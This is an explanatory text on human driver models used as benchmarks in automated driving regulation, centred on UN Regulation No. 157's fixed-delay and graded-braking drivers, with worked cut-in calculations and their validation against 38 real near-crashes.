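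The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of realism: matching the statistics of real traffic, reacting plausibly to whatever the automated car does, and reproducing the recorded behaviour or the mental processes behind it. Jiang's random cars came close to matching the statistics of real traffic but did not react to anyone. The goal-based model in Swamy's task got the reactions roughly right, although its only traffic data came from one person driving alone.

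An automated car that has to plan around people most needs a driver model that reacts plausibly, and a model learned from few demonstrations can compete on this. SMART has seven million parameters and was trained on 150,000 recorded scenes, so no one could fit it to a few lane changes. A small model can still capture how people slow down to avoid a collision, if its designers measure danger in a way that drivers would recognise.

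Siebinga and colleagues suggest a way to decide how much error to allow in such a model. Engineers could feed a controller predictions with errors of a known size and increase the errors until it no longer drives safely and acceptably. The largest error before that point would be the limit for that controller in that situation. Scarì and colleagues' simulator would allow the same test with people in the other car, who could report when the merging car began to worry them. Even if a controller tolerates large errors, Siebinga and colleagues want its designers to publish how far the model departs from human driving, because someone else may later use the model in a controller that tolerates less error.

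## A driver model written into vehicle rules

Siebinga and colleagues would base the required accuracy of a driver model on how much error its controller can tolerate. Regulators need a driver model for a different purpose, to separate the collisions an automated car must prevent from those that nobody could fairly expect it to prevent. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) makes this distinction for automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control speed at up to 130 km/h on roads with a central barrier and no pedestrians or cyclists. An active system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The United Nations treaty list shows 57 parties to the regulation.

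A collision counts as preventable if a simulated "competent and careful human driver" avoids it. An annex offers two such drivers as guidance for three situations: a car cuts in from the next lane, a car ahead changes lanes and reveals an obstacle, or a car ahead brakes suddenly. Both drivers can brake but not steer.

### A cut-in at 90 km/h

The simpler model reacts after a fixed delay. In a cut-in, the modelled driver starts to assess the risk when the centre of the other car is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The assessment takes 0.4 seconds, and another 0.75 seconds pass before the brakes take effect. On a dry road, braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or 7.59 metres per second squared. The driver brakes only if the time to collision is below two seconds.

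Suppose an automated car is travelling at 25 metres per second and another car, travelling at 15, moves into its lane at a steady sideways speed of 1 metre per second. The lanes are 3.5 metres wide and the cars are 1.8 metres wide.

| Phase | Duration | Gap shrinks by |
|---|---|---|
| The other car drifts 0.375 m | 0.375 s | 3.75 m |
| The driver assesses the risk | 0.4 s | 4.0 m |
| The driver gets to the brake | 0.75 s | 7.5 m |
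| Braking builds up | 0.6 s | 5.5 m |
| Full braking until the speeds match | 1.0 s | 3.9 m |
| Total | 3.1 s | 24.7 m |

The car covers 28.75 metres between when the driver starts to assess the risk and when braking begins. The simulated driver avoids the crash if the gap is at least 24.7 metres when the other car first moves sideways, or 21 metres when it has drifted 0.375 metres. A collision from a shorter gap counts as unpreventable.

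The main text of the regulation also contains a binding rule for cut-ins. The system must avoid the collision if

time to collision > closing speed / (2 × 6) + 0.35 s

with the closing speed in metres per second. This is the time needed to match speeds by braking at 6 metres per second squared after 0.35 seconds. The measurement takes place when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane line. In the example, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or 11.8 metres, which corresponds to 23.3 metres when the sideways movement began. The binding rule is therefore slightly stricter than the simulated driver. But it applies only if the sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. A car that moves across at 1.8 metres per second reaches the measuring point after 0.64 seconds, so only the guidance remains.

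### Twenty drivers, a court convention and a brake test

The regulation does not explain its constants, which come from the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver3.0*. The association represents companies whose cars have to meet the standard, so it has an interest in how strict the standard is.

The 0.4 seconds come from a simulator test in which 20 ordinary drivers each experienced a cut-in twice. They took about 0.8 seconds to perceive the risk the first time and 0.4 the second time. The association argues that the first time includes noticing that a cut-in was happening, while drivers in the second test were expecting one. It uses the 0.375-metre drift, taken from observed traffic, to account for the time spent noticing. At a sideways speed of 1 metre per second, the drift and the assessment together take 0.775 seconds, close to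 the 0.8 measured in the first test. At 1.8 metres per second, the highest sideways speed the association derived from traffic data, they take only 0.6.

The association adopted the 0.75-second driver response time that Japanese police and courts use. The braking figures come from specially trained drivers, who reached 0.774 g in an emergency, compared with 0.689 g for ordinary drivers. The document's text does not include the number of people who took the braking test. The two-second limit comes from UN guidelines on collision warnings.

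With ordinary braking, the smallest gap would grow by only 0.8 metres, so the choice of trained drivers matters little in this example. The larger concern is that each constant describes different people. Most of the models in earlier sections estimate their unknowns together, from recordings of whole manoeuvres. This model combines a forewarned volunteer's alertness, a legal convention and a trained driver's braking, and nobody fitted the combination to any real cut-in.

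### A driver who brakes in proportion to the risk

The annex's other simulated driver anticipates. It first checks whether the two cars' paths are likely to cross, by comparing the time the other car needs to close the sideways distance with the time its own car needs to pass. If they are, it compares the gap with a safe distance:

safe distance = 0.75 v + v² / (2 × 4) − u² / (2 × 7) + 2

Here v is the car's own speed and u is the other car's. The formula gives the distance the driver needs to stop comfortably if the other car suddenly brakes at 7 metres per second squared. It assumes that the driver starts braking after 0.75 seconds, slows at 4 metres per second squared and stops with 2 metres to spare. The unsafe distance is calculated the same way, but with the driver's maximum braking of 6 metres per second squared and without the spare 2 metres. When the gap is between the two distances,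 the driver brakes in proportion to the risk.

In the example, the safe distance is 82.8 metres and the unsafe distance 54.8. The regulation subtracts another 2 metres from the actual gap before comparing it with these distances, so the driver starts to brake gently below about 85 metres and brakes at 4 metres per second squared below about 57. A separate measure, based on closing speed, raises the braking to 6 when a crash is near.

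This driver has weaker brakes but starts to react as soon as the other car moves sideways, and needs only 0.75 seconds. It can so avoid the crash from a much shorter gap.

| Standard | Smallest gap when the other car first moves sideways |
|---|---|
| Driver with a fixed delay | 24.7 m |
| Binding rule | 23.3 m |
| Driver with graded braking | about 18 m |

The annex allows guidance from either driver model. If a car crashes after a cut-in at 20 metres, its manufacturer could therefore cite the fixed-delay model to call the collision unpreventable, while an approval authority could cite the other model to call it preventable.

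The graded driver's early reaction can make it brake unnecessarily. Suppose the slower car is 60 metres ahead and drifts towards the lane line at 25 centimetres per second, with no intention of changing lanes. If both cars are 4.5 metres long, the slower car would close the sideways distance in 6.8 seconds, and the automated car would need 6.9 seconds to pass it. The check therefore reports a risk, and the graded driver brakes at about 3.5 metres per second squared. The fixed-delay driver would not brake until the gap was 20 metres.

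### Thirty-eight near-crashes, replayed

In *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025) compared both simulated drivers with real ones in 38 cut-ins from SHRP 2, a US study of everyday driving. In each cut-in, the person had avoided a crash by braking. The researchers reconstructed the other vehicle's motion from the car's front-camera video, replaced the person's reaction with constant speed, and let each simulated driver respond instead. With no response, 24 of the 38 simulated cut-ins ended in a crash.

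| | People | Fixed delay | Graded braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Reacted earlier than the person | | 7 | 28 |
| Reacted later than the person | | 27 | 10 |
| Did not react | | 4 | 0 |
| Median difference from the person | | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Reacted while the other car was still wholly in its lane | 63% | 35% | 71% |

The fixed-delay driver did not react to four of the cut-ins, and none of those led to a crash. In the three cut-ins that did lead to a crash, the other car was moving sideways relatively fast. In the worked example, a car moving sideways at 1 metre per second is about 0.7 metres over the line when the fixed-delay driver begins to brake. At 1.8 metres per second it is 1.6 metres over, already in the driver's path. The studies of emergency braking found that people respond faster when a situation is more urgent, but the fixed-delay driver always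 takes 1.15 seconds.

Olleja and colleagues conclude that the fixed-delay driver model is neither competent nor careful, and that the graded model may be too careful. The graded model braked more than two seconds before the human driver in five events, and in one it braked for a car two lanes away.

Two features of the comparison may make the people look better than they were. The sample contains only near-crashes, so it leaves out anyone who braked too late and crashed. That effect is probably small, because only three of the 685 events in the original search were crashes. The definition of a reaction may matter more. The researchers counted a person as reacting once the car slowed at 0.2 metres per second squared, but *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) assumes that just lifting the foot off the accelerator slows a car at 0.4. Some of the half-second difference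 may therefore be the time people took to move from one pedal to the other, though this doesn't explain away the three crashes.

The sample also excluded distracted drivers and those who steered, and two-thirds of the drivers were under 35. It contained only real cut-ins, so it can't show how often either simulated driver brakes unnecessarily. Olleja and colleagues cite an earlier study by Mattas and colleagues that applied both simulated drivers to ordinary motorway traffic and found that the graded driver often braked for cars that never crossed the lane line.

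### A rule anyone can check, or a model of what people do

The main argument for a simple benchmark is that everyone can work out in advance what it requires. For the cut-in above, a pocket calculator is enough. The association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026) lists transparency and feasibility among its aims. It also notes that showing safety by test driving alone could take about 11 billion miles, and that a manufacturer would have to repeat the driving after changing the system.

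The association deliberately leaves out anticipation. If a lorry ahead carries a load that looks likely to fall, nobody yet knows whether a collision will follow, so the association considers a uniform test inappropriate. It thinks manufacturers should compete on early caution instead. This is a reasonable way to set a minimum, but it doesn't justify a driver who responds too slowly once the danger is clear.

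Olleja and colleagues argue that a benchmark must at least avoid the crashes that careful people avoid. Otherwise, a car could pass the test and still crash where a careful person would not. A benchmark can also be too careful. If a car drifts slightly and then swerves into the lane two seconds later, the graded driver has already slowed for the drift and avoids the crash. The regulation would then class the crash as preventable, even if no careful person would have braked for the drift.

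Their remedy is to make the simulated drivers sensitive to urgency, for example through the other car's sideways speed. The fixed-delay driver would gain little from using that speed only to notice the cut-in sooner. At 1.8 metres per second, the other car drifts 0.375 metres in 0.2 seconds, so noticing it at once would save about 2 metres in the example. The 1.15-second delay that follows would have to shrink as well. That would add one or two constants to the model, and people could still check the result by hand.

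A model fitted more fully to behaviour, such as the one by Schumann and colleagues, would be harder to use as a legal standard. It has 26 main parameters, and because its results vary between runs, regulators would have to decide what share of runs must end in a crash for a collision to count as unpreventable. Before fitting it, they would also have to choose which drivers it should imitate, which they can't determine from recordings alone.

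A benchmark has to be most accurate for cut-ins near the boundary between preventable and unpreventable. The best evidence would come from replaying crashes as well as near-crashes, as Olleja and colleagues recommend. They leave open whether regulations should include simulated human drivers at all.

### Amendments and new rules in 2025 and 2026

The constants above come from the version of the regulation in force since January 2023. A test method published in May 2026, *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), still uses these values for the graded driver. Governments have continued to amend other parts of the regulation. GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle rules, lists a fourth supplement, which followed proposals from 2025, as adopted. Its *UN R157* (2026) also records that the United Kingdom proposed in May 2026 to reword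 the requirement on preventable collisions and require manufacturers to report critical incidents, and that the United Kingdom and Germany proposed in September to change the rules on how manufacturers manage safety after approval.

The UN's draft global rules for fully automated driving took a broader approach. Japan's representative presented the drafts in March 2026. According to the session report collected by GlobalAutoRegs, they rely more on manufacturers' safety management, on monitoring cars in service and on a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe. A manufacturer that wants to show its car matches a competent human driver will probably have to choose a driver model and defend it.

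Some candidate models are already available. *Bringing Human Behaviour into Automated Driving Validation* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) reports that the European project BERTHA has developed models meant to represent the diversity of real drivers. Olleja and colleagues suggest considering a model by Waymo researchers in which the driver responds when events violate their expectations. Waymo has an interest in the choice because it tests its own cars against driver models. An authority could check any such model, whoever built it, by replaying the same 38 cut-ins and ordinary traffic without cut-ins.
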